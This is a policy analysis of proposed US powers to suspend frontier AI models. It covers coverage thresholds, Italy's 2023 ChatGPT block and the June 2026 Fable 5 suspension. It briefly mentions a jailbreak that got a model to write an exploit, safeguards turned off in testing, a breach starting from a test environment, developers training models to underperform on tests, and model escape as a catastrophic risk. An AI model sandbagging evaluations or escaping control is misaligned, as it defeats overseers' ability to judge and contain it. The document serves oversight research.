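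Because the secretary may act only against "the covered entity at issue", an incident at one company wouldn't justify suspending its rivals. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The bill therefore might not have covered the best-known recent case of the behaviour it is meant to stop. Its revenue threshold would also leave smaller providers, including foreign ones, free to pick up customers.

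The penalty for defying an order, up to $20 million a day, may be too low to deter a large AI company. By thezvi's figures, Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter. If the suspended models earned a quarter of that, paying the fine would cost less than losing the sales. The government could also sue, and a company that defied a shutdown after a fatal incident would risk more than the fine. But companies would find it harder to treat a penalty tied to revenue as a business expense.

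Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that can evaluate models and to give it the legal power to act on what it finds. For acute threats, the agency could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour review. It would have to publish a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Rasser concedes that nobody can evaluate a powerful model from scratch in 72 hours, so the agency would check a specific claim against results from its earlier review of the same model. That may work for a jailbreak that a tester can repeat, but a suspicion that several companies' models share a dangerous ability would probably take longer to check.

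In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado asks for written notice, a chance to fix the problem and a right of appeal. Under this proposal, regulators would normally try narrower restrictions before a shutdown. Before restricting an American closed model, the government would also have to show that the dangerous capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems. This test could be very hard to meet for an industry-wide suspension. The government might fail it because of one comparable foreign model, even if few people would switch to that model.

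### Political favouritism

Amodei called for a power to block deployment shortly before his own company received the June letter. According to Rozenshtein, he wanted outside assessments of a model's risks and protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He had reason to worry. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described the government's record for those actions as "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Just Security reports that some observers saw the June order as a continuation of this treatment, since Commerce hadn't explained why it singled out Anthropic.

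Companies could also misuse a shutdown power against each other. The June order followed a report to the government by Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but also invests in it and supplies it with computing power. No independent body is known to have checked Amazon's claim before the order. Rasser thinks an agency with fixed terms for its leaders, public findings and several competing evaluators would be harder to influence than a cabinet secretary who takes a chief executive's call. That seems right, but no such agency exists. The closest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government. It has about 30 staff, and the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at any time.

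An industry-wide order would be harder to use to punish a particular company, because companies the government favours would have to suspend their systems too. Officials could still set the threshold so that only a disliked company's best model exceeds it, or exempt favoured firms.

### Developments since October 2026

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force will review how the government learns of AI failures and how it could respond, including under existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its report is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The Force could recommend wider use of "is informed" letters, but it has no announced power to suspend AI systems itself. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports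 that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose duties include advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Congress may be more willing to act after the November elections. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican colleague, wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. He will then join the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both figures fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so passing a shutdown law over Trump's veto would require substantial Republican support.

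## Which AI systems would the order cover?

An industry-wide order needs to define which systems it suspends in terms that officials can apply and companies can check. Existing laws and orders use five kinds of definition. Each would suspend some harmless systems and leave some dangerous ones on sale.

| Basis of the class | Test in an existing text | Harmless systems it could suspend | Dangerous systems it could miss |
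|---|---|---|---|
| Named models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the June 2026 order | Few, if officials have tested them | Equally capable rivals and successors |
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations (EU) or 10^26 (California) | Large models without dangerous abilities | Efficiently trained models |
| Tested capability | A classified cyber benchmark (US executive order) | Capable models with reliable safeguards | Models with dangers the tests don't measure |
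| Function | "Large chatbot provider" (Illinois bill) | Homework helpers | Coding tools that aren't chatbots |
| Size of provider | More than $500 million in annual revenue (California) | Weak models from large companies | Strong models from small companies |

### Named models

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the models covered by the June order as Anthropic's two most advanced. Naming specific models leaves little doubt about which ones must be suspended, which helps when an order takes effect within hours. But officials would need a new order for each successor, and rivals' models would stay on sale unless officials named them too.

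The European Commission can also single out a general-purpose model under *Article 51* of the AI Act by deciding that it poses "systemic risk", either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists some of the criteria, including the model's number of parameters, its training data and its number of registered users. A popular but weak model could score highly on the last of these. For an industry-wide order, a list of names probably works best as a way to publish the results of some other test.

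### Training computation

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations, meaning additions and multiplications. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers can tell in advance that a model will exceed this threshold, because they allocate computing power before training starts. Like the water depth that defined the 2010 US drilling moratorium, the amount of computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

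American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher. The Commerce Department's withdrawn export rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. California's 2025 law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, uses the same number (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

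A developer can avoid such a threshold by building a model just below it. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, and the 6% cut in training would probably make the model only slightly less capable. California's law counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuning it with another 2 × 10^25.

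Distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers, are harder to cover. The original version of New York's RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, according to the New York State Senate's text. JD Supra reports that this applied when the computing costs exceeded $5 million, and that California has no explicit equivalent. New York has since dropped the provision. A developer could therefore keep a large model for its own use and sell a distilled version that falls below the threshold.

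Better training methods also weaken the test. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability, a model that takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations this year would take 8 × 10^25 next year. It would then fall outside a 10^26 class, although it would be just as dangerous. Cheaper and faster chips also let more companies exceed the threshold with ordinary models. The Commission must adjust its threshold for both changes when necessary, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But adjusting the threshold can't correct both errors, because lowering it to include dangerous models trained with less computation would also include more harmless ones.

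A training threshold also doesn't count the computation used to run a model. A user can get more from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the attempt that works. For example, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

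If each attempt by Kimi K3 has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, roughly the same as for a single attempt with the strongest closed models. This calculation is optimistic, because repeated attempts may fail for the same reason and a real defender may notice the first few. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence for a 10% rate. But cost would hardly stop an attacker from trying again. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a simulated corporate attack costs about £65.

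### Tested capability

Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to judge its danger. The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities reach a certain threshold. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find complicated software flaws and develop ways to exploit them.

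This definition currently supports a voluntary scheme, not a suspension. Under the scheme, developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that this part doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Congress could still use the definition in a suspension law.

Companies might find such a class hard to predict. A developer can plan its training computation, but it may not know how well a model can hack until after building it. If the threshold is secret, the developer also can't check the government's result or easily contest it in court. The government might still keep the threshold secret because a developer that knows the test could train its model to do badly on it. A submission to the European Commission in the Bundestag's lobby register favors capability tests but accepts that a computation threshold could provide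 legal certainty in the near term. Officials can combine the two measures by using computation to choose which models to test and the results to choose which ones to suspend.

Officials would also have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. The British and American testers turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability. That is a sensible way to estimate what a thief or a skilled jailbreaker could do, but ordinary customers get a more restricted model. If only results with safeguards count, a company could free its model from the suspension by improving its filters, and a newly discovered jailbreak could make the model subject to it again. The developer of an open-weight model would gain little from adding safeguards, because users who run their own copies can remove them.

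The June executive order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that is mediocre at hacking but gives expert help with biological weapons would fall outside it. California's law defines catastrophic risk to include help with such weapons, serious crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A suspension order that covered all these risks would need separate tests for each, and some are probably much less developed than the tests for hacking.

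### Function and provider size

China's exam restrictions applied only to photographed questions, so in effect they defined what was covered by function. This works when the danger comes from a particular use, such as cheating in an exam. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill that would require safety plans, applies to a "large chatbot provider" as well as to frontier developers. "Chatbot" would be a poor category for a suspension. The same model can answer questions in an app and write software through a direct connection, so an order against chatbots would leave hackers with the version they probably prefer. An order against "hacking tools" would cover too much, including software that security teams use to find and repair flaws.

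Laws based on provider size use revenue, which accountants can check. California applies its stricter duties to frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding these duties by splitting into smaller ones. New York replaced its computation-based test for large developers with the same $500 million threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses $500 million.

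But a company's revenue last year is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are now. A start-up that earned $50 million in 2026 could release a very capable model in January 2027 and stay outside the class until 2028. California's legislators recognized part of this problem, acknowledging in their findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

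Exempt start-ups could also pick up the suspended companies' customers, as they could under the AI Kill Switch Act. Size thresholds may be more useful for deciding which companies must register. New York's amended act, as published by the State Senate, bars large developers from operating frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must name three contacts, so officials would at least know whom to call.

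### Products, copies and exemptions

*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) lists fraud detection and tools that help doctors make decisions among the products that businesses build on frontier models. A suspension order would not need to name these products, because they lose the model when its provider stops supplying it. It would need to cover companies that host models, however. Under New York's law, a company that only hosts or builds on another developer's model is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An order that used this definition could stop a model's developer while a cloud company continued to sell access to its own copy of the model.

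The order would need a separate rule for fine-tuned versions. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under EU guidelines, later versions by the original provider count as the same model. Freshfields reports that another company becomes the provider of a modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training computation to modify it. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 10^25 operations, far more than a small firm would use to adapt a model to its own documents.

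That threshold makes sense for deciding who has to write the documentation, but it would be risky as the boundary of a suspension, because a company could train a suspended model heavily enough to claim it had made a new one. It would be safer for the order to cover every version derived from a suspended model unless that version passes its own test. Officials should also be able to test fine-tuned versions of models outside the class, since extra training on hacking tasks could make a previously harmless model capable enough to belong in it.

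The withdrawn American export rule exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. That was reasonable for an export rule, because foreigners could already download them. A suspension order could stop domestic hosting, but private copies would be hard to find. A copy of a suspended American model running in a Chicago office would keep part of the dangerous use going. It would not count as leakage, since the model isn't foreign, or as a fallback.

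An order might not cover a company's own use of its models. California's law says a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so an order that used this definition would let a company keep using a suspended model internally to write code and perhaps train its successor. But internal systems can hurt outsiders too. In the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI was running models with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it believed was isolated. New York's original definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use but exempted evaluation, so it wouldn't have covered this case either. An order that covered internal use would still have to permit some testing, or nobody could show that a suspended model had become safe. It could require testers to use isolated systems that an outside inspector had checked.

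Exemptions for medical and safety uses are the hardest to refuse. The June executive order encourages access to defensive AI tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations need help finding flaws in their software before attackers do, and a suspension could take that help away while attackers use foreign models. A hospital may also have built a diagnostic tool around a model that it cannot quickly replace.

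But each exemption keeps the model running and gives someone an account that a criminal could steal. It also gives exempt companies an advantage over competitors. Hayes and colleagues raise the same concern about the executive order's "trusted partners", who get early access to new models under criteria that nobody has defined. A suspension law could reduce the problem by exempting only narrow uses, such as repairing a hospital's own software, setting a fixed end date for each exemption, and publishing a list of users.

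### How the boundary changes leakage

An order that covers a narrower class of AI systems leaves more domestic models for users to switch to, so fewer users switch to foreign providers. In the earlier example, an order to all three domestic firms displaces 80 users. Half of them switch to the foreign firm, because it and the option of using no AI each have a pull of 10.

Now suppose the order leaves some older domestic models available, and that together they attract displaced users as strongly as a firm with 20 users would. The total pull of the remaining options is 20 + 10 + 10 = 40, so half of the 80 displaced users choose an older model, a quarter switch to foreign providers and a quarter stop using AI. Leakage falls to 20 users, or 25%.

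leakage rate = foreign pull ÷ (foreign pull + fallback pull + pull of using no AI)

| Pull of the fallback models | Users who move to them | Users who go abroad | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| 10 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 33% |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| 40 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 17% |

The suspended companies may own the fallback models, and would then also keep some of their customers and income. This gives officials two reasons to define the class narrowly. A very low threshold would remove almost every fallback. The EU guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 operations, and The Stack reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at or above that level. Suspending the domestic ones would raise the leakage rate back towards 50%.

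Fallback models will also be better replacements for some tasks than for others. Suppose 40 of the displaced users translate documents and find the fallback models very good, with a pull of 40, while the other 40 write difficult software and find them poor, with a pull of 5. About 7 of the translators and 16 of the programmers go abroad. The leakage rate is 28% overall but 40% among the programmers. If the order is meant to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the programmers' rate probably matters more, because their work needs capabilities closer to the ones that worried officials.

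### A sample definition

A workable definition for an order about cyberattacks could combine several of these tests:

1. Officials test every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting fine-tuning and the training of any larger model from which the developer distilled it. They can test a smaller model if they publish a reason.
2. A model enters the suspended class if, with its safeguards off, it completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in at least five of ten attempts, or takes control of the target software in at least 10 of 41 tasks on ExploitBench, a benchmark of recent software flaws.
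3. Providers and hosting companies must stop offering the model and its derived versions to everyone except users with a narrow, temporary exemption. The developer can use it internally only for testing on isolated systems.

Claude Mythos Preview would probably fall inside the class. Anthropic reported that the model, working on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The government would still have to run both tests, because a company's description of its own model doesn't count as a score.

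The order would not cover Kimi K3, so Americans could keep using it during the suspension. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts and took full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models took full control in an average of 20. Officials could lower the network-attack threshold to one success in ten, which would extend the order to Kimi K3 and stop American cloud companies from hosting it. But the lower threshold would also suspend every domestic model that succeeded at least that often, and nobody could recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

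OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would need testing. Anthropic said in June that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, but finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack. If GPT-5.5 scored below both thresholds, it would be an obvious fallback for Anthropic's customers. OpenAI would gain many of the customers that Anthropic lost, and fewer would move to foreign providers.

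## What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023?

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023, after the national data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people there. Several groups of economists have used the episode to estimate what people lose when an AI service disappears. None of them measured how many users moved to another provider, so the case offers limited evidence on whether suspensions shift users to foreign providers.

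### The order and OpenAI's response

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed information about users' conversations and subscribers' payments. Ten days later the Garante's president used an urgent procedure to issue the order, which took effect immediately. In a statement that VareseNews (2023) reprinted, the authority cited the leak and also said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting it.

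The Garante's order restricted the use of data, not access to the website. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, and OpenAI itself responded by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante didn't order Italian network operators to block the site, so users could still reach it by appearing to be in another country. The order applied only to OpenAI, so other AI companies could keep serving Italians.

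On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the Garante. It spoke to the regulator by video two days later and then asked it to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions, and OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April. It had to publish a notice about its use of personal data in training, let people object to that use, and let them correct or erase false information about themselves. It also had to change the legal basis it relied on and ask users for their age. The last two conditions, a plan for stricter age checks and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

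ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy and opt-out form more visible and to add a form that people across the EU could use to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. A company can make such changes in a few weeks. If a government suspended models because they were too good at hacking, providers would need better safeguards or different models, which would probably take longer.

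### The fine and the court ruling

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome's court of first instance. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a financial guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

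The dispute was about which country's authority could decide the case. EU privacy law gives the lead on cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main European base. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before then. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the pending case to Ireland. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

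The ruling doesn't make the 2023 block unlawful, because the Garante issued that order before OpenAI had a recognised European base. But the Garante would find it harder to issue a similar order against OpenAI today, because it would have to leave the case to the Irish regulator or rely on the three-month urgent procedure.

### Did programmers produce less?

The best-known estimate of the block's effect is that Italian programmers' output fell by half. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which uses hourly records of 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italy with Austria and France before and after the block. In the first two business days after the block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a release, a finished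 version of a program that others can install. The difference disappeared over the next three business days.

This result is much narrower than a halving of output. Broader measures, which count activities such as submitting code, showed no significant change, nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation. Releases are also rare. On an average day, 2.4% of users with an organisation published one, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. This group had about 960 Italian users, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 fewer occasions over two days on which someone published a release. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%.

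A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a different main finding. They studied 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and looked at four workdays before and after the block. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced users, who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the block. Experienced users closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs or other tasks on a project.

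Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that losing ChatGPT helped beginners because they had been wasting time on its mistakes. They cite a test of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. But the evidence for the gain is mixed. After the researchers correct for having tested many outcomes at once, the rise in beginners' output on the main measure is no longer statistically significant, though the rise in the share of beginners' proposed changes that project owners accepted remains significant. The fall in issues closed by experienced users was only weakly significant even before the correction.

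The two papers' findings seem so different mainly because they measure different things. The second paper counts submitted code and closed issues as output, as well as releases. About 23% of users produced some output on an average day, roughly ten times the share who published a release in the first paper. A programmer who postponed a release but kept submitting code would count as less productive in the first paper but not in the second. The second paper's main estimates also combine users with and without an organisation and average over four workdays, while the first paper's 50% fall appeared only among users with an organisation and only in the first two business days. Kreitmeir and Raschky don't explicitly explain the change, but the second paper reverses the first less than it seems to, because the first paper's broader measures already showed no significant effect.

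### A longer study

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Italian users' productivity, measured as the total number of new projects, code submissions and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the block. They also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although that result is only weakly significant.

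| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time under the block | Two business days, then three more | Four business days | Four weeks |
| Main result | Releases down about 50% for two days, among users with an organisation | No significant overall change in output | Productivity down 6.4% |
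| Newer users | No significant change in releases | About 10% more likely to produce something at first | Productivity down 15.2% |

The studies from 2024 and 2025 disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest quarter of users lost 15.2% of their productivity and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users saw no significant change. They argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied too short a period to capture this. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues' own estimate for all users already shows a fall of about 8% in the first week. Differences in the samples and the definition of a beginner may also matter. Bonabi and colleagues also use total counts, which a few very active users can strongly affect. The longer study is the better guide to a suspension that lasts weeks, but I wouldn't put much weight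 on either result for beginners until someone reconciles them.

Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italian users took part in 9.6% more "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing each other's code, after ChatGPT returned. They attribute this to ChatGPT. But users also had ChatGPT before the block, so its return alone doesn't explain why they shared more afterward than before. Users may have been catching up on reviews they had postponed.

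### Effects on investors

Stock-market evidence also suggests a loss. Besides the fall in share prices described earlier, Bertomeu and colleagues found that bid-ask spreads on Italian shares widened during the block. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller accepts, tends to widen when traders worry that the other side knows more than they do.

The effect was largest for companies with few institutional investors, few foreign investors and little analyst coverage, according to *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), a university news release about the study. This fits the explanation that small Italian investors had used ChatGPT to make sense of company information. Foreign investors could still use it, so shares they traded heavily should have been less affected. But the spreads don't measure how many investors used ChatGPT, and uncertainty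 about future AI rules could also have widened them.

### How much use moved elsewhere?

Some Italians looked for a way around the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from trends in other EU countries. The average increase over the working week was 20.6 points. Google adjusts the scale for each country and period, so these points aren't percentages of all Italian searches. The search data also don't show whether people installed a VPN or whether it worked.

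Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address by passing traffic through several computers. Use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9.4% over the week, while use of ordinary entry points hardly changed. These figures are better evidence of what people did than searches are, but people use Tor for many purposes, and the rise doesn't show what share of ChatGPT's Italian users turned to bridges. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use.

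The studies of output can't show how many users got around the block or found a replacement. Suppose a third of Italian programmers had used ChatGPT. The 6.4% fall could mean that none of them did either and each lost about 19% of their output, or that half kept using ChatGPT through a VPN and the other half lost about 38% each. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out a large effect of VPNs by looking only at the first week, when they assumed that few people had one. That assumption is doubtful because VPN searches jumped on the first working day of that week.

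Switching to another AI service is just as hard to measure, partly because researchers disagree about what was available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues say both launched later, Bard in the EU in July 2023 and Claude in Europe in May 2024, and conclude that users had no general-purpose alternative. Their dates are probably right, but they checked only three of the best-known competitors.

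Programmers still had GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool that GitHub developed with OpenAI. To test whether they switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. Switching to Copilot could explain the smaller drop, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that any switching took place.

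Even an accurate count of Italian VPN users would be a poor guide to how users would respond to an industry-wide suspension. Italians could use a VPN to reach ChatGPT because OpenAI still ran it in other countries. If the US government ordered American providers to switch off a model worldwide, a VPN could not restore access, and users who wanted a substitute would have to choose a different model. The Italian case is more relevant to an order that covers only users in the United States. They could connect through another country, as Italians did, unless providers also checked payment details or identity documents.

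The block was also short, and ChatGPT was only four months old when it began. Few companies could have come to depend on it by then, and OpenAI and the Garante were negotiating within days, so waiting was reasonable. Many companies now rely on AI much more heavily. A firm whose software sends thousands of requests a day to a model can't get around a block by having an employee install a VPN, but it has far more reason to pay for a replacement than firms did in 2023. It also has more models to choose from, including open-weight ones it can run itself. Leakage from a long suspension today would probably be higher than in Italy, although the Italian data don't provide a baseline.

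### Italy's order against DeepSeek

At the start of 2025, the Garante used a similar power to limit how the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek processed Italian users' data, after people had downloaded the app millions of times within days (Garante, 2026). Users who gave up DeepSeek had an easier choice than ChatGPT's users had in 2023, because they could switch to ChatGPT, which was legal in Italy again. The case shows that a national authority can direct an order at a Chinese provider as well as an American one. Enforcing the order may be harder, since a provider with little business in Europe has less to lose by ignoring it. Such an order also does not stop an Italian firm from running its own copy of a DeepSeek model.

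## Where did users go when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026?

Most people who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 probably switched to another American model, often an older one from Anthropic. American companies also increased their use of Chinese models that month, and some news reports linked this to the suspension. But that use had started growing months earlier, and it kept growing after Fable 5 returned.

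### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries had access to Mythos through this partner programme.

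On the evening of 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called senior officials about a jailbreak his researchers had found, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter covered every location outside the United States and foreign nationals inside the country. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

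The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so customers went without it for about 18 days. Mythos 5's foreign partners waited longer because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models, according to 赵's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大*. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. RANE (2026) reports that these findings made the White House worry about China's access.

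In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

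### Four days of use

Few customers had time to depend on Fable 5. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to AI models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days of its release, Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Despite this fast growth, Opus 4.8 was still handling far more requests when Fable 5 was withdrawn. For many customers, the suspension meant returning to the model they had used the week before.

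Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July, Fable 5's daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level. But nine in ten of the teams that used it that month had never used it before. Vercel infers that the work returned but came from different customers.

The 90% figure is the share of July's teams that were new, so it doesn't measure how many of the original customers left for good. If 100 teams tried Fable 5 in its first four days and 1,000 used it during July, nine in ten of July's teams would be new even if all of the original 100 had come back.

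### Anthropic's share on OpenRouter

The most detailed figures come from *Quantitative Analysis*, an independent study of daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The study counts only the tokens in users' prompts. Tokens are the short pieces of text that providers use to measure and charge for use of their models.

| Share of prompt tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (launch week) | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change since launch week, in points |
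|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| Zhipu AI (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −2.6 |

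The study concludes that most of what Anthropic lost went to GLM, the model family of Zhipu AI (Z.ai), but its numbers don't support this very well.

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points from the week Fable 5 launched to the end of June, but only 1.5 points compared with the week before the launch. Its volume rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to 5.95 trillion in launch week. In the last week of June, two weeks into the suspension, it was 5.63 trillion, still over a fifth higher than before the launch. MiniMax, a Chinese company that the order didn't affect, lost more share than Anthropic, falling 4.3 points from launch week.

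GLM's share in early June can't have been zero, because the study's daily table lists GLM-5.1, an older version, at about 63 billion tokens a day, or 1.8% of the total for the first week. The weekly table probably leaves out GLM-5.1 throughout, since the later shares of 4.7% and 6.7% roughly match the daily figures for the new GLM-5.2 alone. With both versions included, GLM's share rose from about 1.3% in launch week to 7.2% at the end of June.

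The table also shows little sign of a general move from American to Chinese models. The Chinese companies in it together held 67.6% in launch week and 65.8% in the last week of June. GLM gained less than DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent together lost. Unlisted companies grew from almost nothing to nearly 5% over the same period. Even if all of them were Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by only about 3 points.

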